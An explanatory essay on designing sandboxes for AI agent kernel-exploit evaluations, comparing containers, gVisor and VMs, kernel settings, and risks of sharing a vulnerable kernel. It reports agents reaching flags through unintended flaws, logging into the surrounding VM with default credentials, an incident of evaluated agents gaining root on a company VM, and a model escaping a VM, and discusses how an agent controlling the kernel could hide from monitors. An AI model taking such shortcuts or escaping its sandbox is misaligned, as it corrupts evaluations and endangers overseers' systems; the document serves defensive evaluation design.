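A VM lets the evaluator choose the kernel, but every kernel old enough to have one known flaw has others. Marchand and colleagues used kernel 4.4.1 for their CVE-2017-16995 task, and that version also has Dirty COW. During development, agents in their benchmark sometimes reached the flag through kernel flaws that the designers had not meant to include. Marchand and colleagues say that release 4.4.110 fixed CVE-2017-16995, but Horn's test shows that the flaw was still in 4.4.122. Kernel 4.4.1 is vulnerable either way.

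An agent that exploits a different kernel flaw from the intended one can make the score misleading, because flaws differ in difficulty. Marchand and colleagues rate the difficulty of their Dirty COW task 3 out of 5 and that of their CVE-2017-16995 task 5 out of 5. An agent that used Dirty COW in the second task would really escape and obtain a genuine flag, but it would get credit for one of the hardest exploits in the benchmark after doing something considerably easier.

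Marchand and colleagues state that an agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to measure. They supply a reference solution for every task. Running it establishes the "if" by proving that the intended flaw is present and that someone with the right skill can reach the flag. It can't establish the "only if", because it doesn't reveal other flaws in the kernel. To check for that, the researchers read the transcripts of successful escapes to see which route the agent had taken.

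An old kernel kept for one vulnerability can contain many others. Ubuntu's April 2018 notice covers 39 CVE numbers, including CVE-2017-16995. Many of the others would be of little use to an agent in a VM. Some are in USB drivers and require the attacker to be physically near the machine, and others can only crash it. But according to the notice, several more might allow an attacker to run arbitrary code, and an Ubuntu kernel from just before that update would contain those too.

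Designers can reduce the problem by choosing the newest kernel that still has the intended flaw. For CVE-2017-16995 in the 4.4 series, that is 4.4.122, which has the Dirty COW fix from 4.4.26 and more than a hundred other updates that 4.4.1 lacks. It still lacks every fix made since March 2018, so flaws found later remain. Designers can also apply individual fixes to the old kernel or leave out parts the task does not need. Marchand and colleagues removed unneeded kernel features for this reason. Each such change makes the intended route more likely to be the only one, but makes the target less like a kernel on a real server.

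### A virtual machine started inside a container

Some published benchmarks distribute kernel tasks as containers, which is possible because a container can boot the vulnerable kernel in a VM. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), every Linux flaw has its own Docker container, which builds a kernel from source with the parts that the flaw requires switched on, then boots it in a VM. The testing software compiles the agent's program, runs it in the VM under an unprivileged account, and records its output and the kernel's log. Changes to the VM's files go into a temporary layer, so every attempt starts from a clean state.

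The container here packages the compiler, the source code and the hypervisor software. The agent's program runs in the VM, so its system calls go to the VM's kernel, which contains the flaw. The container's own processes use the host's kernel, which can be fully patched. If the testing software ran the agent's program directly in the container, the program would also use the host's kernel, and the exploit would fail.

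The industry standard for running containers also allows for "VM containers", which hide the VM more thoroughly because people start and stop them like ordinary containers. *Not Every Container Has an Operating System Inside* points out that their configuration specifies a hypervisor, a kernel and a VM image, which is separate from the ordinary container image. The operator therefore chooses the kernel. An evaluator could run the same container image with a vulnerable kernel and then with a patched one, and get two different tasks.

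Readers therefore can't tell from the word "container" in a benchmark's description whether the benchmark can test kernel exploitation. That depends on which kernel handles the system calls of the program the agent attacks from.

### A substitute kernel in an ordinary program

Other systems place a substitute kernel between the container and the host. The best known, Google's gVisor, includes a program called the Sentry that intercepts most of the container's system calls and handles them itself. The Sentry runs on the host as an ordinary process and passes only a few kinds of request to the host's kernel.

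The Sentry cannot replace a VM as a way to give each container its own vulnerable Linux kernel, because it is different software from Linux. It gives applications the same kind of service through its own code, which does not contain the mistakes behind Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe. An exploit for a Linux flaw typically depends on exactly how Linux arranges its memory or handles some unusual sequence of calls, so it does not work against the Sentry.

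According to *AI Code Sandboxes*, programs under gVisor generally can't reach a flaw in the host's kernel through system calls, because the Sentry handles most of those calls first. If an evaluator deliberately installed an old, vulnerable host kernel and then added gVisor for safety, the agent probably couldn't complete the exploit task.

Substitute kernels also have vulnerabilities. *AI Code Sandboxes* counts three in gVisor during the period it studied, while *ClawLess* (2026), which proposes a security design for AI agents, counts one in ten years for containers of this type. An agent that exploited one of them would show that it can attack gVisor. This would be notable, but it would not be evidence that the agent can exploit the Linux kernel.

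### What a failed attempt shows

Suppose a benchmark has 30 privilege escalation tasks, all in ordinary containers. In 24 of them, the agent can escalate through a misconfiguration. The other 6 are each based on a specific kernel flaw and use an image of a distribution that once had it. The laboratory's hosts are fully patched. An agent solves 18 of the misconfiguration tasks and none of the kernel tasks, for an overall score of 60%. The laboratory concludes that the agent is good at exploiting misconfigurations and cannot exploit kernels.

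The first half of that conclusion is sound, since the agent solved 75% of the misconfiguration tasks. The second half is unsupported because the six kernel flaws were absent from the test environment, so no one could have exploited them, however skilled. The laboratory should drop those six tasks from the total and report that it did not test kernel exploitation.

A patched kernel may still have undiscovered flaws, so in principle an agent could have solved the six tasks by finding a new one. That is a different and usually much harder problem than exploiting a flaw that others have already described. An agent's failure to find a new flaw in a short test is almost no evidence of whether it could have exploited Dirty Pipe on a kernel that had it.

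The laboratory could have found the six broken tasks by first running a known exploit for each flaw, since all six exploits would have failed on its patched hosts. The same precaution guards against the "no new privileges" setting. An agent's failure on a task counts against it only if the known exploit works there.

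## Driver bugs and kernel settings

A container image can't supply a flawed driver, because drivers are kernel code and containers use the host's kernel. It also can't control most of the settings that make a kernel easier or harder to attack. But some of these settings can differ between containers on one host, and an ordinary VM can't reproduce every driver flaw.

### Where drivers come from

A driver turns general requests, such as "send this packet", into the operations of a particular device. Developers can build a driver into the kernel or compile it as a module that the kernel loads when needed. Distributions ship thousands of modules, but most machines use only a small share of them.

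The kernel often loads modules automatically. If a program tries to mount a file system type the kernel doesn't recognise, the kernel runs a helper program, normally /sbin/modprobe, to load the missing module, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/* (1998). Some requests that ordinary users may make, such as opening a socket for a rarely used network protocol, can also trigger module loading.

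The helper runs on the host and looks for modules in the host's files, not the container's image, even when the request comes from a container. A task based on a flaw in a rarely used module therefore works only if the host has that module on its disk. Two laboratories with the same kernel version can get different results if only one has installed the distribution's package of extra modules. An administrator can also turn off automatic loading, which makes the flaw unreachable unless somebody loads the module deliberately.

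A program in a default Docker container can't load a module deliberately, because it lacks the capability and the seccomp filter blocks the calls. An operator can grant the capability, and the default filter then adjusts to allow the matching calls, according to Docker's *Running containers*. This creates more problems than it solves:

- The module becomes part of the host's only kernel. Every container on the host gets the flaw, and the module stays loaded after the container that brought it has stopped.
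- A module normally has to match the kernel that loads it. A driver compiled for Debian 10's 4.19 kernel won't load into a 6.12 kernel, so the designer would have to adapt the flawed code to each laboratory's host.
- An agent that became root in the container could load a module of its own and take control of the kernel without exploiting the driver at all. A guide to protecting the kernel in the Linux kernel documentation singles out the ability to load arbitrary modules as a reason why root is so hard to defend against.

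The evaluator could load the flawed module from the host instead. The container then needs no extra capability, but the flaw still exposes every other container on that host. Even this fails on some hardened hosts, because the administrator has disabled module loading, and re-enabling it requires a reboot.

### Devices and other ways to reach the code

Exploiting many driver flaws also requires the device itself. A wireless card's driver, for example, sets up the card and creates the interface that programs use to send it requests only after the kernel finds a card the driver supports. On a machine without the card, loading the module puts the faulty code in memory, but programs usually have no way to run it.

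Even when the host has the device, a default container can't use it, because Docker gives such containers no access to the host's hardware. An operator can share chosen devices one at a time. Docker's example uses FUSE, a kernel feature that lets ordinary programs provide file systems. A container can mount a FUSE file system only if it has both the FUSE device and the necessary capability. The FUSE code is in the host's kernel regardless, so an agent could fail a task based on a FUSE flaw because its container lacks the device or the capability, even though the flaw is present.

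Some kernel code needs no hardware, and containers can reach more of it. One example is CVE-2026-31431, or Copy Fail, which Ubuntu describes as a local privilege escalation flaw. An attacker reaches it through the kernel's cryptographic interface, which programs use by opening a special type of socket. Docker has since changed its default filter to refuse that type of socket. With the same image and the same unpatched kernel, an agent in a container may therefore be able to reach the flaw under an old version of Docker but not under a current one.

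### Build options, boot parameters and run-time settings

Two kernels of the same version can behave differently because of their settings. The way an evaluator can change a setting depends on when the setting takes effect.

| Kind of setting | When the kernel adopts it | Example | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build option | When somebody compiles the kernel | Whether the kernel includes AppArmor | Compile another kernel and boot it |
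| Boot parameter | When the machine starts | Turning off KASLR | Reboot with a different parameter |
| Run-time setting (sysctl) | When an administrator writes a new value | Whether ordinary users may load eBPF programs | Usually at once, as root |

**Build options** determine which code the kernel contains. AppArmor, which restricts what individual programs may do, is optional. Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* reports that the security company Qualys found nine flaws, collectively called CrackArmor, in AppArmor's kernel code. An attacker needs only an ordinary account to exploit them, and the effects range from crashing the system to becoming root. A kernel compiled without AppArmor has none of these flaws, even if its version number is in the affected range.

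Build options also set the defaults for some run-time settings, such as whether ordinary users may read the kernel's log or load eBPF programs. An administrator can change these two settings later, so the build file alone does not show what a running kernel allows.

**Boot parameters** are settings that the kernel reads once, as it starts. The most important one here turns off KASLR, a defence that places the kernel at a random memory address at each boot. Most distributions build KASLR in and leave it on. Many exploits have to redirect the kernel to a particular piece of its own code or change a particular record, so the attacker needs the right address. An attacker can work that out in advance from a copy of the same kernel if KASLR is off, but otherwise usually has to discover the random shift first, often with a second flaw that leaks an address.

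The run-time setting randomize_va_space controls whether the memory of ordinary programs is randomised, including the locations of their libraries and stacks. It is easily confused with KASLR, which randomises the kernel's own address and is unaffected by this setting. An evaluator who set randomize_va_space to 0 to "turn off address randomisation" would have made a faulty sudo easier to exploit, but probably not a kernel flaw.

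Run-time settings, usually called sysctls, appear as files under /proc/sys. Most can be changed freely, but a few can only be made stricter. For example, an administrator can stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by writing 1 or 2 to the relevant file. The administrator can later undo a 2, but a 1 stays in force until the machine reboots. If one test writes a 1 on a shared host, every later test that needs eBPF from an ordinary account will fail until somebody restarts the host.

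### Which sysctls can differ between containers

Namespaces give containers their own copies of some sysctls (kernel settings). Kubernetes's list of these covers shared memory, message queues and semaphores (counters that programs use to coordinate), along with many network settings. Docker's list is similar, and Docker does not support changing a setting from a container if that would also change the host, according to a copy of its manual in Co-op Cloud's *Add support for setting sysctls*. Neither list includes the settings that matter most for defending against kernel exploits.

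| Sysctl | What it controls | Can two containers on one host differ? |
|---|---|---|
| net.ipv4.ip_forward | Whether to forward packets between networks | Yes |
| kernel.msgmax | The largest message in a queue, normally 8,192 bytes | Yes |
| kernel.shmmni | The number of shared-memory segments, normally up to 4,096 | Yes |
| kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled | Whether ordinary users may load eBPF programs | No |
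| kernel.kptr_restrict | How the kernel hides its own addresses | No |
| kernel.dmesg_restrict | Whether ordinary users may read the kernel's log | No |
| kernel.io_uring_disabled | Who may start using io_uring | No |
| kernel.panic_on_oops | Whether a serious kernel error stops the whole machine | No |

The "yes" rows apply only to containers with their own namespaces. Kubernetes won't let a container set network sysctls if it shares the host's network. Some settings are also global on older kernels. The setting for SYN cookies, a defence against floods of false connections, is global on Linux 4.5 and earlier. The limit on how many connections the firewall tracks was global until 5.12.2, although a container could change it. This affects evaluators who keep old kernels for their vulnerabilities. Both settings would be global on the 4.4.1 kernel that Marchand and colleagues used, and the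 connection limit would also be global on a 5.10.101 kernel kept for Dirty Pipe.

Kubernetes also divides per-container settings into "safe" ones, which cannot affect other containers or harm the machine, and "unsafe" ones, which an administrator must permit on each machine. A container that requests an unsafe setting without permission will not start. This is fairly good for a test, because the evaluator sees an error instead of a low score.

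Global settings can determine whether a flaw is usable. To use CVE-2017-16995, for example, an attacker has to submit an eBPF program to the kernel's checker. If the host stops ordinary users from doing this, an agent with an ordinary account can't use the flaw, even on kernel 4.4.1. Docker's default filter also blocks the call that loads eBPF programs, so an evaluator who wants this flaw to be reachable from a container has to relax the filter as well as choose the right host setting.

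Other global settings also affect how hard the kernel is to exploit. An exploit developer often reads the kernel's log after a failed attempt to see where the kernel failed. If the host restricts the log, the agent can't use those messages. Another setting, kptr_restrict, hides kernel addresses, which makes KASLR harder to defeat. At 0, the kernel prints a scrambled value in place of an address. At 1, it prints zeros unless the reader has the CAP_SYSLOG capability, which root in a default container lacks. At 2, it prints zeros for everyone.

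Kernel settings also affect how many times an agent can try an exploit. By default, Linux tries to continue after many kinds of kernel error, so an agent with an unreliable exploit may be able to run it again. With panic_on_oops set to 1, the first such error stops the machine. Suppose an exploit works 30% of the time and every failure causes such an error. The agent succeeds 30% of the time if the first error stops the kernel, but about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) if the kernel keeps running and the agent can try five times. This assumes that the tries are independent and earlier errors do no lasting damage. An evaluator who compares two agents on differently configured hosts could mistake that gap for a difference in skill.

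### Access to user namespaces

User namespaces need separate treatment because Linux has no single setting that controls them on every system. According to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, attackers have repeatedly exploited kernel flaws through the extra code that these namespaces expose. For one such flaw, CVE-2022-0185, Datadog Security Labs notes that Docker's default filter blocks the system call the exploit uses to create namespaces.

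The mainline kernel's max_user_namespaces setting limits how many user namespaces each user in a given user namespace can create, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Documentation for /proc/sys/user/* (2016) explains. When a user creates a namespace inside another, the kernel also counts it against the limits of the users who created the outer ones. A container with its own user namespace can therefore have a lower limit than the host but is still bound by the host's limit. If the host's limit is 0, nobody on the machine, including root, can create a user namespace.

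Debian, Ubuntu and some other distributions have also added a kernel setting that turns user namespaces on or off. Ubuntu's developers call it a "big hammer" and regard it as an emergency measure, because disabling user namespaces breaks desktop environments, container software and other programs that use them for legitimate isolation.

Ubuntu 23.10 and 24.04 introduced a more selective control, based on AppArmor, that lets an administrator allow user namespaces for programs that need them and restrict them for the rest. According to the 24.04 release notes, quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024), a program without a profile (a set of AppArmor rules) gets a default one that denies it capabilities inside the namespace. The program may therefore create a namespace but be unable to do anything useful with it.

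An evaluator cannot tell from the kernel version whether this control is active. Ubuntu's apparmor package turns it on, and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, says the control does not affect older releases, even those running the same 6.5 kernel as Ubuntu 23.10. Other software can turn it off. LXD, a program for managing containers and VMs, disables it completely while running. Installing LXD on a test machine for an unrelated purpose could therefore make kernel flaws easier to reach, even if the evaluator did not change the kernel or any task.

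### Two targets that differ in two settings

To test whether two common defences make a known kernel flaw harder for an agent to exploit, an evaluator should use two targets with the same kernel and files. The hardened target enables KASLR and prevents ordinary users from creating user namespaces, while the open target does neither.

Two containers on one host can't differ in KASLR, because both use the host's kernel, whose address is set at boot. Replacing a container doesn't change that address, so it stays the same for ten attempts in ten new containers unless somebody reboots the host in between. If an exploit depends partly on guessing the address, those attempts are not independent tests of whether the guess works.

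The evaluator could tell the agent in the open target the kernel's address in memory. For some exploits, this would have much the same effect as turning KASLR off. But the evaluator would have to look up the address after every reboot, and the test would measure the effect of a hint. The agent would also no longer need to check for KASLR itself.

**User namespaces in two containers.** An evaluator can test whether user namespaces help an agent by running it in a hardened container that blocks new ones and an open container that allows them. Docker's default system-call filter already blocks them, so the hardened container can use it unchanged. The open container needs a modified filter that allows them. Removing its filter entirely would be simpler, but would also allow eBPF, io_uring and dozens of other system calls. If the agent then did better, the evaluator could not tell which change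 had helped.

Changing only the rules for creating namespaces is more precise, but the container still differs from an ordinary machine. The default filter also blocks mounting, even after the agent becomes root in a new namespace. A flaw in the code for mounting file systems might therefore be unreachable in this container, although namespace root could reach it on an ordinary machine.

The hardened container also behaves differently from a machine that restricts user namespaces. In the container, Docker's filter blocks a request to create a user namespace with a "Permission denied" error. On Ubuntu 24.04, the request may succeed but give the process no usable capabilities in the new namespace. Setting the maximum number of user namespaces to 0 produces another error. An agent that uses error messages to decide what to try next could reach a different conclusion in each case.

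A closer imitation gives each container its own user namespace and sets max_user_namespaces to 0 in only one of them. The kernel then applies its normal rule and rejects that container's requests to create user namespaces. The other container can create them only if its filter and the host allow it. KASLR is the same in both containers. Kubernetes 1.37 has an experimental feature that can apply such limits to containers with their own user namespaces.

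An evaluator can give two VMs different KASLR and namespace settings without imitating either setting. The evaluator boots both VMs from the same kernel file, turns KASLR off with a boot parameter in the open VM, and sets the namespace limit to 0 in the hardened one. Each VM's kernel applies its own settings, regardless of those of the physical machine's kernel. Rebooting the hardened VM before each attempt also gives its kernel a new random address.

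| Set-up | Can the targets differ in KASLR? | Can they differ in access to user namespaces? |
|---|---|---|
| Two containers on one host, with different seccomp filters | No | Partly |
| Two containers on one host, each with its own user namespace and limit | No | Yes, if the host and the filter permit it |
| Two VMs | Yes | Yes |

Even with VMs, two targets are not enough to separate the effects of two defences. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts on a VM with both defences off and 2 of 10 on a VM with both on, either defence might account for the whole drop. The evaluator needs two more VMs, each with only one defence on. Ten attempts on each of the four VMs require 40 boots, all from the same kernel file. ExploitGym measured how defences of this kind affect agents.

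To make the test repeatable, the evaluator should publish the kernel's build options, boot parameters and sysctl values along with the kernel itself.

### Hardware that virtual machines lack

VMs limit which driver flaws a test can cover, because they usually present only a few simple virtual devices, such as a disk, a network card and a basic display. The guest kernel has real drivers for these devices, and an agent can attack any flaws in them. But a typical VM has no wireless card, modern graphics processor or specialised chips with vendor-written drivers. An evaluator can install a vulnerable graphics driver in the VM, but most of its code will never run without the hardware.

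One solution is emulation, in which software imitates the missing device closely enough for its ordinary driver to work. Hypervisor software can imitate some real network and sound cards, many of them old. Imitating a modern graphics processor well enough to trigger a particular flaw could take far more work than writing the rest of the task. Linux includes a module that simulates wireless cards. Developers can use it to test the wireless code that many drivers share, but it doesn't run any vendor's driver, so it can't reproduce a flaw in one.

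The other solution is to give the VM direct use of a physical device. The guest kernel then runs the real driver with the real hardware, but the VM is less separated from the physical machine. This is also hard to scale because each simultaneous attempt may need its own graphics card, although some cards can be divided among several VMs. Restoring the VM's disk after an attempt does not restore the card, which has its own memory and often its own firmware (built-in software).

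A container can test driver bugs more realistically than an ordinary VM. If an operator shares a graphics card with a container on a physical machine, programs in the container send requests to the real driver in the host's kernel. The agent can then attack the driver without emulation, but a successful attack gives the agent control of the evaluator's own machine.

Under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, a guest kernel by default turns off a watchdog that detects when a processor has stopped responding. An exploit that freezes a processor might therefore trigger a warning or a crash on a physical machine but leave a VM hanging until the testing software restarts it. An evaluator can turn the watchdog back on with a boot parameter.

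The importance of the missing hardware depends on which machines the test is meant to represent. Many cloud servers are VMs with simple virtual devices, so a test VM can match them closely. Laptops and phones depend on wireless, graphics and vendor drivers, so an agent's results in an ordinary VM are much weaker evidence of what it could do to them.

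## Why containers should not share a deliberately vulnerable kernel

An evaluator can let agents in containers attack a kernel flaw by installing the flawed kernel on the host. But the same kernel keeps the containers apart, so an agent that solves the task gains control over every other run on that machine.

The kernel keeps every container's namespaces, capabilities, seccomp filters and resource limits in its own memory, and a successful exploit lets the agent change them. Fifty containers on one host therefore all depend on the same kernel for isolation, and a single exploit defeats that isolation for all of them.

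The host usually holds more than containers. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 50 attempts at a Dirty COW task, each in its own container, on one host with kernel 4.4.1. In a simple set-up, the testing software runs on that host too. In Inspect, AISI's framework for testing AI models, this software sends requests to the model's provider and passes the agent's commands to the target, as Marchand and colleagues describe. It needs an API key and a network connection to the provider, even if the containers have no internet access. The host may also store the flags, the transcripts and scores of earlier runs, and passwords for the laboratory's other systems.

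An agent in one of these containers could take over the host, crash it, or leave behind changes that affect the other runs.

### Compromise

An agent can misuse the host without being malicious. It is told to find a flag, and once it controls the kernel, copying another run's flag may be quicker than finishing the task as planned. During development of Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, agents twice logged in to the surrounding VM with well-known default credentials instead of exploiting the container flaws. The researchers then turned off password logins and replaced the default keys. Because each attempt had its own VM, each shortcut spoiled only that attempt's score and did not expose any other attempt.

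On a shared host, one successful exploit would cast doubt on the other 49 results. The agent might have read another run's files, edited a transcript or changed a score. The evaluator can't rule this out from the host's logs, because an attacker who controls the kernel can change them too. If the evaluator copies the logs to another machine as the host writes them, they can still trust the entries from before the exploit, but have to discard the later ones.

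The damage can also spread beyond the host. The host's kernel enforces the firewall rules that keep a container off the laboratory's network, so an agent that controls the kernel can remove them. A firewall on a separate machine still works, but it may allow the host connections that no container should have.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a Linux kernel flaw to gain root on a virtual machine running containers, according to an OpenAI incident report and Kovacs (2026), *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*.

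### Crashes

A failed exploit can also corrupt memory and crash the kernel, which stops every container on the host.

Suppose that each of the 50 runs has a 2% chance of crashing the kernel, that these chances are independent, and that a crash interrupts every run on the host. The chance that at least one run crashes the kernel, and so interrupts all 50, is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

With one VM per run, the chance of at least one crash is the same, but each crash ends only the run that caused it. On average, one run in 50 is lost instead of about 32.

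| Runs at the same time | Chance of at least one crash | Average number of runs lost on a shared kernel | Average number of runs lost with one VM each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 32 | 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 87 | 2 |
| 200 | 98% | 196 | 4 |

These figures overstate the loss if many runs finish before the crash. However, Marchand and colleagues found that in long runs of their benchmark, agents sometimes crashed their own test machines, typically early in the attempt. An early crash on a shared host would interrupt most of the other runs.

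When containers share a kernel and the evaluator restarts the whole batch of 50 runs until a batch finishes without a crash, getting 50 results takes about 2.7 batches on average, or 137 started runs. With separate VMs, the evaluator would repeat only the crashed runs and start about 51 in total.

Discarding every batch in which an agent crashed the shared kernel would also bias the results, because the remaining batches may be those in which agents attempted fewer risky exploits. With one VM per run, the evaluator can count a crash as a failure of the agent that caused it.

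Sharing a kernel also distorts comparisons between agents. If a host has 25 runs by an agent that crashes the kernel 1% of the time and 25 by another that does so 4% of the time, the chance of an interruption is about 72%. The interruption affects both agents equally, although the second agent causes about four-fifths of the crashes. The first agent's interrupted runs would be recorded as failures unless someone checked which container had crashed the machine.

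### Contamination

The hardest harm to notice is a change that leaves the host running. The Linux kernel keeps recently used file contents in memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading the disk repeatedly. Containers that start from the same image normally share its files, so the kernel can give them all the same cached contents. A container gets its own copy of a file when it changes that file.

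Some kernel flaws break this arrangement. Dirty Pipe lets a process change the cached contents of a file it only has permission to read. The kernel doesn't treat this as a write, so it doesn't make a separate copy for the container. If an agent in one container alters a shared library this way, the other 49 containers may then load it.

The other agents' results could then be wrong. They may fail a task they could have solved because the altered library crashes, or succeed because the first agent's change weakened a program's security checks. Their transcripts would show an ordinary attempt against what appeared to be the right files.

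Discarding the containers wouldn't fix this, because a new container from the same image can receive the same altered contents for as long as the kernel keeps them in memory. After a reboot, the kernel reads the original file from disk, and an investigator who compares that file with the published image finds nothing wrong. Rebooting the host to clean it up may therefore also destroy the evidence of which runs were affected.

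Other shared state causes milder versions of the same problem. If the host lets containers read the kernel's log, error messages from one agent's failed exploit may help another agent correct its own. After a serious error, the kernel may keep running but never release a lock that the failed process held, so programs in other containers that need the lock wait forever. Attempts made under these conditions are not independent, and an evaluator who calculates a margin of error as if they were will overstate how precise the result is.

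### Five defences

An evaluator might try to keep the vulnerable host and add protection. The table shows how five common defences affect the task and the other runs. It has two rows each for seccomp filters and disposable hosts, because their effects depend on how the evaluator uses them.

| Defence | Can the agent still exploit the flaw? | If it does, are the other runs protected? |
|---|---|---|
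| Seccomp filter that blocks a call the exploit needs | No | Does not arise |
| Seccomp filter that allows those calls | Yes | No |
| Separate user namespace for each container | Usually | No |
| Substitute kernel, such as gVisor | Usually not | Does not arise |
| Patched host kernel | No | Does not arise |
| Disposable host for several runs | Yes | Only the runs on other hosts |
| Disposable VM for each run | Yes | Yes, unless the agent also gets past the hypervisor |

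A seccomp filter can check which system call a program makes and the plain values passed with it, but not data stored elsewhere in the program's memory. It can therefore block a type of call but often can't distinguish an exploit's use of that call from a legitimate one. Blocking the call that loads eBPF programs prevents exploitation of CVE-2017-16995 and has little effect on most software. Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe are in memory and pipe code that ordinary programs use constantly, so a filter strict enough to block either exploit could also stop legitimate programs in the target. A filter that leaves the intended flaw reachable can still block access to other flaws in an old kernel, which makes the score easier to interpret. But it doesn't protect other runs on the same kernel from a successful exploit, because the agent then controls the kernel that enforces the filter.

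User namespaces can limit the damage from a misconfiguration, but they don't reliably stop kernel exploits. If root in the container maps to an ordinary account on the host, an agent that reaches the host's files through a misconfiguration has only that account's access to them. A kernel exploit gets around this because the attacker can change the kernel's records of user IDs and namespaces. Some exploits need a capability in the initial user namespace and would fail, but then user namespaces have blocked the exploit that the test was meant to allow. With other exploits, the agent can still reach the flaw, and the other runs on the same kernel remain exposed.

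A substitute kernel such as gVisor protects the host but also keeps the agent from reaching the flaw. A VM container avoids this problem because the operator can give it a vulnerable guest kernel. It also adds little startup time. According to Northflank, a cloud hosting company, VM containers made with Kata Containers start in one to two seconds, while gVisor and ordinary containers start in milliseconds. The difference is negligible if an attempt lasts an hour.

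Patching the host kernel removes the flaw for every container, which is the right choice when the test covers only misconfigurations. The evaluator has to keep applying patches because new kernel flaws now appear often. In a kernel-exploit task, however, patching removes the flaw the agent is supposed to attack.

Even switching off one kernel feature can spoil another task that shares the kernel. Marchand and colleagues switched eBPF off in the 4.8.1 kernel they used for a task about packet sockets (which let programs send and receive raw network packets), because eBPF offered an easier route than the intended flaw. They left it on in the 4.4.1 kernel, where an eBPF flaw was the intended target. If both tasks had shared one kernel, leaving eBPF on would have kept the easier route open in the first task, and switching it off would have blocked the intended exploit in the second.

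Finally, the evaluator can start a disposable host with the vulnerable kernel, let the agent attack it, and then delete the whole machine instead of just the container. This keeps the flaw but removes any altered files, settings or cached contents before the next run. How well it protects other runs depends on how many share the machine. If the 50 runs are split evenly across ten disposable hosts, each host has about a 10% chance of a crash, and the average loss is about five runs instead of 32. However, an agent that takes over a host still controls the four other runs on it.

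Running each attempt on its own host avoids this. The hosts could be physical machines, but 50 simultaneous attempts would need 50 of them. Running 50 two-hour attempts one after another on a single machine would take 100 hours, plus the time to reinstall its software after each. Reinstalling may not be enough either, because an attacker who controls the kernel can sometimes change the machine's firmware, which survives a new installation. VMs need less hardware and time and reduce the firmware risk, so single-run hosts are usually VMs.

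According to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026), Docker itself runs its hosted sandboxes for AI coding agents in microVMs, which are small VMs with few virtual devices. Marchand and colleagues write that large providers of AI services typically use microVMs or substitute kernels, while many open-source agent tools still use ordinary Docker containers because containers are fast and compatible with existing software.

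### The conflict between safety and a working target

All these results have the same cause. A kernel exploit task measures whether an agent can take control of the kernel that handles its system calls. If that kernel also separates the runs, an agent that succeeds breaks the separation. A defence inside the kernel can protect the other runs only by stopping the agent from taking control, and then the task no longer measures anything. The solution is to give the agent a vulnerable kernel to attack and use a separate, patched kernel with a hypervisor to keep the runs apart.

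Detecting a successful exploit and stopping the agent before it does anything else is difficult when containers share a kernel. A monitor on the same host depends on the kernel that the agent has just taken over, so the agent may be able to hide its actions from it. A monitor outside the host doesn't depend on that kernel, but its only quick way to stop an agent that controls the kernel is to stop the machine, which also ends the other 49 runs.

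Giving an agent credit as soon as it triggers the flaw, without requiring full control, wouldn't solve the problem either. Triggering the flaw often crashes the kernel, and an agent that can go further might do so before the scoring software reacts.

Telling the agent to leave the other runs alone is also weak protection. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, covers tests in which evaluators have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. It cautions against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards to manage the risk. In a kernel exploit test, the instructions also conflict, because the evaluator asks the agent to break the kernel's restrictions but respect some of them.

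### Official advice on container isolation

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in 2022 and 2024 that the kernel's separation of containers is generally not a strong security boundary on its own, according to Marchand and colleagues. The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with containers inside the VM to remove network access and privileges that the software doesn't need. In August 2026 it also urged organisations to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for AI agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

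The preference for hypervisors predates AI agents. An older UK government page, *cloud security guidance separation*, since withdrawn, describes a hypervisor as the usual way to keep a cloud provider's customers apart, with separate physical hardware as an occasional alternative. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), a commentary on payment-card security guidance, quotes Microsoft's position that Windows containers provide a security boundary only when a hypervisor isolates them, not when they share a kernel.

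*Five Recommendations for Securing Cloud Containers* (2021), from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, allows more sharing and suggests grouping tasks with similar security needs on one host. It treats containers as a way to divide up tasks and VMs as a way to isolate them. Fifty attempts at one exploit task should be separated like customers who don't trust one another, because each attempt is a potential attacker of the other 49, even though their needs might seem similar because they use the same files and have the same owner.

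Misconfiguration tests can still reasonably use containers on a patched host, preferably inside a VM. For a kernel test, the NCSC's layered arrangement works if each run has its own VM with its own vulnerable kernel. A container inside that VM can hold the task's programs, while the hypervisor separates the VM from other runs.

### The limits of a virtual machine

A VM is a stronger boundary than a container, but not a perfect one. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, explains that an operating system kernel typically exposes more code to attack than a hypervisor does. An agent that controls a guest kernel can still attack the hypervisor through the virtual disk, network card and other devices that the hypervisor provides.

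*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits who tested whether OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of a VM. The model succeeded often enough for the researcher to conclude that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain a capable hacking agent. Even running the VM with a display added code that the agent could exploit. Evaluators should therefore remove virtual devices that the task doesn't need and keep both the hypervisor and the physical machine's kernel patched.

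Marchand and colleagues treat attacks on the hypervisor as outside the scope of their benchmark and build the outer layer without known vulnerabilities. The testing software, Inspect, runs outside the VM, so an agent that controls the VM doesn't control Inspect. The benchmark can also use VMs rented from Amazon, which puts the attacked machine on different hardware from the evaluator's computer. An agent that broke through the hypervisor would then threaten the cloud provider, so the evaluator needs the provider's permission for this kind of test.

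Precautions outside the VM limit the damage if an agent escapes. The Australian guidance recommends restricting permissions, using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. A stolen key that expires after an hour and pays for only one run is far less useful than a permanent key to the laboratory's account.

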